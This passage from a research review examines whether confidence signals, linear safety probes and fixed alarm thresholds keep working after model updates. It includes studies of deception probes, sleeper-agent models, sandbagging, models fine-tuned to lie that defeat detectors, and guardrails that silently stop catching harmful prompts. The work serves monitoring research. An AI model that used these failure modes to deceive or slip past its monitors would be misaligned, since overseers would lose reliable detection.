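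However, reasoning also made this model much worse at the task. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 12.8% on problems without a planted mistake, and from 27.9% to 1.2% on problems with one. Reasoning normally helps with arithmetic, so something in the set-up may have cut off or garbled the answers. The reversal may not occur in a model that reasons properly.

Further training can also reverse the relationship between confidence and correctness. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared Qwen models after different kinds of further training. After reinforcement learning, right answers mostly came from reasoning with high confidence, so filtering by confidence helped. With the method the study calls OPD, wrong reasoning gradually came to have higher confidence than right reasoning, and selecting the highest-confidence answers made the results worse. Unlike switching reasoning on, further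 training changes the model's weights, so a developer could see this reversal after an ordinary update.

### Moving a fitted signal to another model family

Althoubi also tested whether a combination of the six signals, fitted on one model family, would work on another. The table gives the AUROC, then the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of being right and the observed frequency.

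| Fitted on | Used on Gemma 3 | Used on Olmo 3 | Used on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.819 / 0.148 | 0.837 / 0.343 | 0.728 / 0.142 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.813 / 0.264 | 0.870 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 / 0.189 | 0.864 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.099 |

The ranking mostly held, and only the combination fitted on Gemma and used on Qwen3 did much worse than Qwen3's own combination. This is not very surprising, because agreement had the largest weight in every model, so all the combinations rank answers in roughly the same way.

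Calibration carried over less reliably than ranking. The combination fitted on Gemma ranked Olmo's answers almost as well as Olmo's own did, but its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for Olmo's own. An error that large could mean predicting a 60% chance of being right for answers that are right 94% of the time. But the combination fitted on Qwen3 was as well calibrated on Olmo as Olmo's own.

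Response length may be part of the reason. The Olmo models wrote about ten times as many tokens as the Gemma models. A combination fitted on Gemma could penalize nearly all of Olmo's answers for their length, which would lower every predicted probability without changing their order much.

### The dispute over response length

Response length is the easiest signal to measure, since it only requires counting tokens. The idea is that a model writes more when it is unsure, so longer responses are more likely to be wrong. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has been trained to reason.

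Averaged over ten sets of questions, length had an AUROC of 0.57 in Qwen2.5-32B and between 0.68 and 0.76 in four reasoning models built on it. Stated confidence changed much less after reasoning training, from 0.68 to between 0.66 and 0.71. Adding the two signals together usually worked better than either alone.

In one case, reasoning training reversed the relationship between response length and correctness. On short factual questions from NonambigQA, length had an AUROC of 0.42 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so its longer responses were slightly more likely to be right. For OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model built on it, the AUROC was 0.74, so shorter responses were more likely to be right. With a prompt that asked for five guesses before the final answer, Devic and colleagues found no reversal, and the AUROC was 0.65 both before and after the training.

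They also checked two other explanations. Harder problems need longer solutions, so length might just measure difficulty, but it still predicted errors among maths problems that GPT-4o had rated as equally difficult. The second possible explanation was that GRPO, a common training algorithm, penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. When the researchers trained the 7B model with a version that removes this imbalance, the AUROC for length still rose, though only from 0.56 to 0.59, while the AUROC for stated confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.57.

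Althoubi disagrees that response length is a useful signal only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of at least 0.838 in all eight configurations, averaging 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it. The highest, 0.929, came from Gemma 3 27B, which the study classes as having had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the different findings to answer format. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. Length had AUROCs of 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice, compared with 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths.

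Answer format explains why length worked so well on MATH-500 even without reasoning training, but it can't explain the improvement that Devic and colleagues found, because they used the same questions before and after training. Two of their ten sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, also ask for short free answers rather than multiple choice, and length became a better signal on both. On TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 0.61 to between 0.75 and 0.85.

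The two results are compatible if the signal depends on how much response length varies, and why. Any model writes more on harder competition maths problems. But even a hard factual question can have a one-line answer, so a model may need reasoning training before the length of its responses is very informative.

Switching reasoning on and off can't test this directly, because both modes of Qwen3 have had the training. But the results slightly favour Devic and colleagues. With reasoning on, the AUROC for length on MATH-500 rose from 0.838 to 0.868 at 8B and from 0.854 to 0.865 at 32B. On the other four benchmarks, it rose from about 0.73 to 0.74 at 8B and from about 0.73 to 0.75 at 32B. These rises are small and have no published intervals. The averages over all eight configurations hide them because the Gemma models did so well on MATH-500.

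Length also affects signals that seem to measure something else. The number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the part that length could predict. The hedge count had looked useful only because longer responses contain more words of every kind. Devic and colleagues interpret a similar correlation in the opposite direction, arguing that length is a useful signal because it tracks the points where the model could have taken a different path. Neither study can show the direction of causation.

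Later work supports length as a rough but not uniform signal. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, though the lengths of right and wrong responses overlapped a lot. Pandey and colleagues describe both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models. Typical length also differs between models, so a response that is unusually long for one may be ordinary for another. Switching reasoning on changes the typical length even when the weights stay the same. A limit of 5,000 tokens would be nearly three times Qwen3-8B's average with reasoning off, but well below its average with reasoning on.

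## When a probe still ranks correctly after a model update

Confidence, agreement and response length all depend on what the monitored model writes, while a probe depends on the model's internal activations. An update can change those activations even where the answers stay the same. Whether the old probe still works depends on how the activations changed.

### How a linear probe computes a score

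To build a probe that detects harmful requests, a developer might run a few hundred prompts, labelled safe or unsafe, through the model and record the activations at one layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each prompt are a list of 4,096 numbers, called coordinates.

Some coordinates have much larger values than others, so the developer standardises them. This means subtracting each coordinate's average over the training prompts, μ, and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. Training then chooses a weight w for each coordinate and an offset b, and the score is

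$$s = w_1z_1 + \dots + w_dz_d + b, \qquad z_j = \frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

In a model with only two coordinates, a prompt might have the values 6 and 30. If the averages are 4 and 20 and the standard deviations are 2 and 10, both standardised values are 1. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an offset of −0.5, the probe's score is 1.5. If the probe is a logistic regression, a score of 0 means an estimated 50% chance that the prompt is unsafe, and 1.5 means about 82%.

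The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far along it a prompt lies. Moving a prompt at right angles to that direction doesn't change its score. A prompt with standardised values of 2 and −2 also scores 1.5, although it is in quite a different place.

A developer who keeps the probe after an update keeps all of these numbers, including the averages and standard deviations from the old model.

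### Shifts, stretches and rotations

The simplest change shifts every score by the same amount. For example, if an update lowers the first standardised value by 1 for every prompt, every score falls by 1.5. The prompts keep their order, so AUROC doesn't change, but fewer of them score above any fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measured how such changes affect false-alarm rates.

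Stretching all the standardised values equally also preserves the order, but stretching only some of them may not. Suppose prompt A has the values 1 and 0, and prompt B has 0 and 2. Before adding the offset, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0. If the update doubles only the second value, B's score rises to 2.0, while A's stays at 1.5.

Rotation is the change that researchers have studied most closely. Draw a line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt. An update can turn this line away from the probe's direction, which leaves the two groups closer together when measured along the old direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the effect for two equally large, round clouds of normally distributed points. If their centres are d′ standard deviations apart, the best probe has

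$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After a rotation by an angle θ, the old probe's separation is only d′ cos θ. For a probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.90, this gives:

| Rotation | Separation kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.90 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.89 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.85 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |
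| 120° | −50% | 0.26 |

Fairly large rotations therefore do little damage, and the ranking reverses only beyond 90°.

### Why a probe means nothing on an unrelated model

A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so it can't produce a score on a model with 3,584 coordinates. If the two models have the same number of coordinates, the probe produces a score, but the score is meaningless because the 17th coordinate of one model has no particular connection to the 17th coordinate of the other. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of a right angle, and at 90° the AUROC is 0.50.

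A component built for one model can fail on another even when the two have learned much the same thing. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes a small network trained several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The distances between images were nearly the same each time, but their coordinates differed, so a component built for one network was useless on another.

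Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a related result for language models. If two models give identical output scores for every input, then under some technical conditions their final-layer activations are related by

$$x' = Ax + c$$

where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed shift. A developer who knows A and c can translate a probe from one model to the other exactly. Copying the weights across without translating them won't work in general.

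An updated model is a much easier case than an unrelated one, because its training starts from the old model's weights, so the coordinates keep at least some of their meaning. Tsatsos cites earlier work at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detected the trigger carried over between sleeper agents built from the same base model, but not between different base models.

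### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of model update. Five were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights alone. Three of these updates added adapters trained for general instruction-following, safety and the removal of personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

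The probes had four targets: harmful prompts, prompts containing personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts that are unsafe, not just unsafe-sounding. Duan calls the last target "refusal-compliance", although its labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refuses them. Each test used one of six layers and one of five training samples. All 2,520 completed combinations, or cells, had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more.

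| Update | Cells | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Same adapters, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to change the model, quantization is meant to preserve its behaviour, and it also seems to leave the activations mostly unchanged. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, as expected, because the merged model does the same calculation in a different form.

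The number of cells makes the percentages look more precise than they are. The five training samples overlap, the merged adapters repeat the unmerged ones, and all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from just eight adapters. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is very large and appeared in both models.

The frequency of large drops across all updates also varied widely by target, from 57% of cells for personal information to 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. Only 16 of the 768 large drops came from quantization, so the rate after fine-tuning alone must have been at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

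The personal-information probes also started out weaker, with a median AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the refusal-compliance probes. Duan suggests that they depend on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness. One of the adapters directly retrained how the models handle personal information. But safety training didn't do similar damage to the refusal-compliance probes, so training on a topic doesn't always break the probe for it.

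Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether the information had disappeared. The retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models usually still separated the two kinds of prompt, but along a direction that the original probe's weights no longer matched.

The loss of AUROC after an update is partly predictable. Duan trained a statistical model to predict it from facts available before the updated model is tested, such as the layer, the target and the probe's original quality. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a language model absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, hardly an improvement, but the study included only two language models and so provided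 little training data for this test. A developer could use such predictions to decide which probes to check first.

### Distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos got a much more encouraging result. He trained probes on four base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was the developer's own chat model, built from the same base. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

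The probes had to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in both groups. For example, "kill" appears in the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" and in the unsafe version about a person. Each test used a type of prompt absent from the probe's training data.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: AUROC, rotation | Chat: AUROC, rotation |
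|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 35° | 0.872, 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 35° | 0.925, 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 31° | 0.926, 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 31° | 0.938, 17° |

The line between safe and unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.027. With so few prompts, a real loss of a few hundredths is still possible. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of prompts that are harmful or only sound harmful, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

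The size of the rotation predicted the change in AUROC poorly. Tsatsos also found that distillation rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", about as much as it rotated the safety direction.

A probe can still rank prompts correctly after an update rotates the line between the average safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose the probe uses only the first of two coordinates, where the averages are 2 units apart. An update leaves the first coordinate unchanged but adds a difference of 1.4 units between the averages on the second. This rotates the line between them by 35°, but the probe's scores don't change because it ignores the second coordinate.

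A new probe using both coordinates would have a separation of 2.44 units. The old probe keeps 2 of those units, or 82%, the same share as for 35° in the earlier table. The AUROC falls in that table because the total separation is held constant, whereas here the separation has grown enough to compensate.

Something like this seems to have happened in the real models. In all eight cases, a probe trained on the successor separated the prompts better than the original probe had on the base model. On the distilled models, the old probes achieved 88% to 98% of the separation that new probes did, somewhat more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Four model families are too few to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

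A probe could also keep working after an update because it mostly responds to particular words in the prompt, and the successor receives the same words. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone, using short sequences of characters. On XSTest, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20, so the probes used more than wording. On OR-Bench, its AUROC was 0.640 and the probes' lead ranged from 0.03, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the OR-Bench result is therefore weak evidence that anything deeper than wording survived the update.

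### What could explain the difference

The two studies differ in too many ways to be treated as one experiment with contradictory results.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Chat models | Base models |
| Update | Quantization or a small adapter | Distillation or instruction tuning |
| Token position | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt | Average of the last eight tokens of the raw prompt |
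| Monitored property | Harm, personal information, stakes, unsafe or only unsafe-sounding | Unsafe or only unsafe-sounding |
| Training data | Four datasets, up to 1,000 examples each | XSTest, 450 examples |
| Layer | Six fixed layers, counted equally | The best layer on the training data |

The amount of retraining doesn't explain the difference in any simple way, because distillation on 800,000 examples involves much more training than fitting a small adapter. What the training teaches may matter more. Tsatsos also tested some models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations had hardly changed, so these tests couldn't show whether a probe still works after activations shift.

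The studies agree where they overlap most. Duan's refusal-compliance probes also used XSTest, and their median AUROC loss was only 0.005. Duan's harmfulness probes, which also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but used a different dataset, had large drops in more than a third of cells. This difference suggests that the monitored property or the training data matters, but these results don't show which.

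There is other evidence that transfer depends on the property being measured. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe for true and false statements trained on the base model was about as accurate on the chat model as the chat model's own probe, ranging from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better. The refusal direction did not carry over. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. The refusal experiment steered the model's behaviour, so a monitoring probe might not fail in the same way. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) tested probes that predict what a model would answer if it didn't refuse, and found that many carried over from base models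 to chat models.

Token position is another possible explanation. The last token of a chat prompt comes just before the model's reply, so training on new replies may change the activations there more than elsewhere. Averaging over eight tokens may also smooth out some of the change. In a small comparison of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. But neither study compared the last token with an eight-token average on the same models.

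The choice of layer probably isn't why Tsatsos's probes kept working. When Tsatsos tested a simpler probe at every layer of every model, the largest loss was 0.030.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

If an update changes how the model encodes the information a probe reads but doesn't destroy that information, the developer may still be able to use the old probe by translating the new activations. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fitted a map on the resulting pairs of activations. The map converts each updated activation into an estimate of the old one, which the old probe then scores. Fitting the map needs no labels because each updated activation is paired with the old activation it should match.

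Duan tested the method on 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105, and realignment repaired the other 111. The test was fairly lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, but many results were much better than that. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on correct pairing.

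A developer needs the old model or its stored activations to do this, and labelled examples to confirm that the repair worked. The developer can reuse the old examples if their labels describe the prompts.

Similar methods can move probes between unrelated models. Lee and Kondor transferred probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without labels from the new model. The sentiment probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.972, but the AUROC of the probe for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. A developer would have had to test both probes to know which one would transfer well.

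Lee and Kondor try to provide a warning by aligning only the directions that a set of existing probes uses. A probe for something outside that set should then transfer badly, and the developer can learn from this that the set doesn't cover it. But for privacy violations, the restricted method had an AUROC of 0.68 on Mistral, while aligning the full activations gave 0.93, so a developer who relied on the warning would have discarded a good probe.

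Most methods for aligning two models' activations pair each layer of one model with one layer of the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network that combines several layers. This network transferred a probe for hallucinations (made-up answers) better than the earlier methods it was compared with.

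Another option is to keep the probe on a separate, fixed model and run the monitored model's transcripts through it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, recorded transcripts from Google's Gemini and replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash, where a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. Updating Gemini doesn't change GLM's internal representations, so the probe still fits them. But the probe can't read Gemini's own activations. It works more like a grader, and the updated Gemini may still produce transcripts unlike those the probe was trained on.

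### Deception probes on new datasets

Duan and Tsatsos both used prompts whose labels stay the same whichever model receives them. Fixed labels isolate the effect of an update on the probe, but they leave out changes in how the model misbehaves. A deception probe has to handle both kinds of change, because the monitored model produces the lies that the probe is meant to detect.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, but the researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence.

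A replication posted on an online forum applied the method to five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of Apollo's datasets, which cover role-played deception, concealed insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset. Role-play probes reversed on sandbagging in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Without those five results, the average is about 0.52, so most of the transfer was close to chance.

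This experiment tested each probe on a different dataset but on the same model it was trained on, so the results don't directly show what happens after a model update. The 70B model had also written all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies. The difference in format may have caused the reversal, since the role-play examples are free-form conversations and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. When the replication cut down the original 70B probe to fit the smaller models, the probe's average AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.49, which is close to chance, as expected from the geometry.

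The reversal depends on the set-up. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) also tested a role-play probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B on sandbagging, and reports an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the forum replication. Yoo and Skapars used a layer about halfway through the model, where earlier work had found the best transfer, while the replication used one about a quarter of the way through. The training also differed in other ways, so the layer may not fully explain the gap.

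Yoo and Skapars also found a better probe by breaking the role-play activations down into 100 main directions of variation and searching for a small set that worked on sandbagging. With about 14 directions, a probe trained only on role-play reached an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging. But the search needed labelled sandbagging examples. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions instead, the AUROC was only 0.662.

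A detector can learn to identify which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained a detector on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text, to detect sandbagging. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. A company that assembled its training examples from several models could train such a detector without noticing.

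### Lies by models that were not trained to lie

Much of the evidence on lie detection comes from models that researchers trained to deceive. Anthropic found in 2024 that simple probes could predict when its sleeper agent models were about to misbehave, but left open whether the probes would work on deception that arose naturally.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected lies from open models that nobody had trained to lie (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Anthropic alignment blog, 2026). They first asked a question neutrally to establish what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure, for example by telling the model to protect a company's reputation. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie, and GPT-5 reviewed it using the full background information.

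The detectors were fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, not probes. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. AUROC reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the original model whether there had been a lie. Transfer seemed to depend on how similar the lies were on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters also worked on models playing chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

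Hopkins and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors failed because their training examples were artificial. Using models' own lies as training examples instead didn't solve the problem. But the study included no models trained to lie, so it didn't test whether a detector validated on such models would work on lies that arise in other ways.

For a more direct comparison, Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender. They checked the written reasoning for evidence that the models knew the truth. When the original models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors had median balanced accuracies of 81% to 85%. On the models trained to lie, the median was 52%, close to chance, for Apollo's type of probe and 65% for a new probe that uses the model's activations after the question "did you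 lie?"

The kind of lie changed along with the model, so Cooney and colleagues also prompted the original models to hide the user's gender in the same way. Apollo's type of probe failed there too, so training wasn't needed to defeat it. The new probe worked well on the prompted version and failed only on the trained one, so the fine-tuning itself appears to have caused that failure. The training in this experiment targeted the behaviour, not the detector. Developers who use a detector's verdicts in training also risk teaching the model to evade the detector instead of being honest.

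All of these results depend on labels that are hard to trust. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, which they could confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that contradicts itself under pressure may be lying, playing a role or simply changing its answer. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels in the study by Hopkins and colleagues, about a quarter changed.

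## Why a fixed alarm threshold drifts even when the ranking holds

A probe with a high AUROC usually scores harmful prompts above harmless ones, but using it as an alarm also requires a threshold for flagging prompts. A company might choose a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts and keep that threshold when it updates the monitored model. If the update shifts the scores, the probe may start flagging 15% of harmless prompts, or hardly any prompts, even if its AUROC barely changes.

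### Moving every score at once

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%.

An update then adds 0.5 to every score. The order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold is now 1.826 standard deviations above the average score for harmless prompts, and the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%. If the update also widens the spread of all the scores by a fifth, the threshold is (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above that average, and the false-alarm rate is 6.4%.

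| Change to every score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Stretched by a fifth, then up by 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |

Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to a shift in scores, because a normal distribution thins out proportionally faster further from its centre. An upward shift of 0.5 standard deviations multiplies the false-alarm rate by 2.5 if the threshold was set for a 5% rate, by 3.4 for 1%, and by 4.8 for 0.1%.

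Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, demonstrated the effect on artificial scores. A pure shift in the scores cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, while AUROC did not change.

### Eighteen updates with a frozen threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured the effect on real updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they used 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, to train a probe on the older model. They set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model.

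Each of the 18 main results combines one update with one of two labelled prompt sets, Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix. The guardrail "fails closed" if its false-alarm rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat (Aegis) | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
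| Same update (WildGuardMix) | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | −0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat (Aegis) | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat (Aegis) | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | +0.005 |
| Same update (WildGuardMix) | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat (Aegis) | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat (Aegis) | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat (Aegis) | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | +0.004 |
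| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base (Aegis) | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |
| **Phase 2 (all WildGuardMix)** | | | |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
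| OLMo-2-7B, then preference training | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, then final stage | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, fine-tuned to preference-trained | 0.8 | 83% → 78% | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, then final stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.000 |

Ten cells failed closed, one failed open, and seven stayed within a factor of two. The largest rise came when Mistral-7B v0.1 went from base to chat model, which took the false-alarm rate on Aegis from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is slightly higher than the ratio of these two figures because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.)

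Detection also nearly doubled, but when harmful prompts are rare, a much smaller share of the alarms are real. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the probe would have raised about 140 alarms before the update, 28% of them real. After the update, it would raise nearly 1,600, only 5% of them real. The extra alarms also fall heavily on harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words. With a probe at a slightly later layer, the same update raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the probe flagged from 5% to 48%.

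The one update that failed open, Mistral's chat model from v0.1 to v0.2, made the guardrail flag far fewer prompts. False alarms fell by about 95%, but the guardrail caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. At the same 1% rate of harmful prompts, precision would rise from roughly 43% to 87%. A reviewer would see fewer alarms, most of them real, and would have little reason to suspect that the probe was now missing most harmful prompts.

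AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. All 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria, which are that AUROC falls by less than 0.05 and ends at 0.70 or higher. Comparing the two models' activations doesn't give a reliable warning either. False alarms tripled from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, even though a standard measure of similarity between their activations stayed above 0.99 at every layer (1 means identical up to rotation and scale).

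Some of the smaller changes could be partly luck. In Phase 1, Shire and Kim set the threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts, so it depended on roughly the ten highest scores. They therefore repeated the random split 1,000 times. For the largest rise, the middle 95% of ratios ran from 10 to 33, so that failure is not in doubt. But for four of the ten cells that failed closed, the range included 2.

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, only five cells failed closed, and the same one still failed open. Another five had failed closed at the 1% setting but no longer did. Their ratios were 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% setting and 1.6 to 1.8 at the 5% setting. The normal example predicts this pattern, which does not show that the looser threshold avoided drift.

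The false-alarm rate of Tsatsos's probes also drifted, although their ranking held up after distillation. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and on the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68%. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold, an estimated 50% chance of harm, rather than one set for a particular false-alarm rate.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

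The guardrail failed in eight of nine Phase 1 cells but only three of nine Phase 2 cells. This difference doesn't show that turning a base model into a chat model disturbs a threshold more than later updates do, because almost everything else changed between the phases too.

In Phase 1, Shire and Kim gave both models the raw text of each prompt, even when the newer one was a chat model that normally expects special formatting. In Phase 2, chat models received prompts in their usual format, and the probe averaged activations only over the user's message. The phases also used different mixes of prompts. Shire and Kim chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule fixed before they saw any results, but they had no such rule for Phase 1.

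Even within Phase 2, the text around the prompt changed along with the weights in both cells that failed closed. The new Llama model adds a default system message, and OLMo's base model has no chat format.

The direction of the drift can also depend on which token positions the probe uses. When Shire and Kim took activations from the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the message, no Phase 2 cell failed closed, and false alarms for the Llama chat update halved instead of doubling. They also reselected the layer and the probe's settings for this test, so the change in position may not fully explain the different results.

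Controlled fine-tunes give better evidence that the kind of training matters. Shire and Kim trained small adapters for Mistral-7B v0.1 on either general instructions (Alpaca) or safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF), for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 with the general data and about 10 with the safety data, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful.

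They had also predicted that more training would do more damage, but in every case the damage was greatest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 or 400. So a developer can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe. But each result comes from a single training run, and another run might give quite different numbers.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation of harmless prompts' scores explain most of the drift. This is called the "two-moment model" because the mean and the variance (the standard deviation squared) are the first two moments of a distribution.

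The model takes each harmless prompt's old score x and moves it to where it would be if the update had only shifted and stretched the scores:

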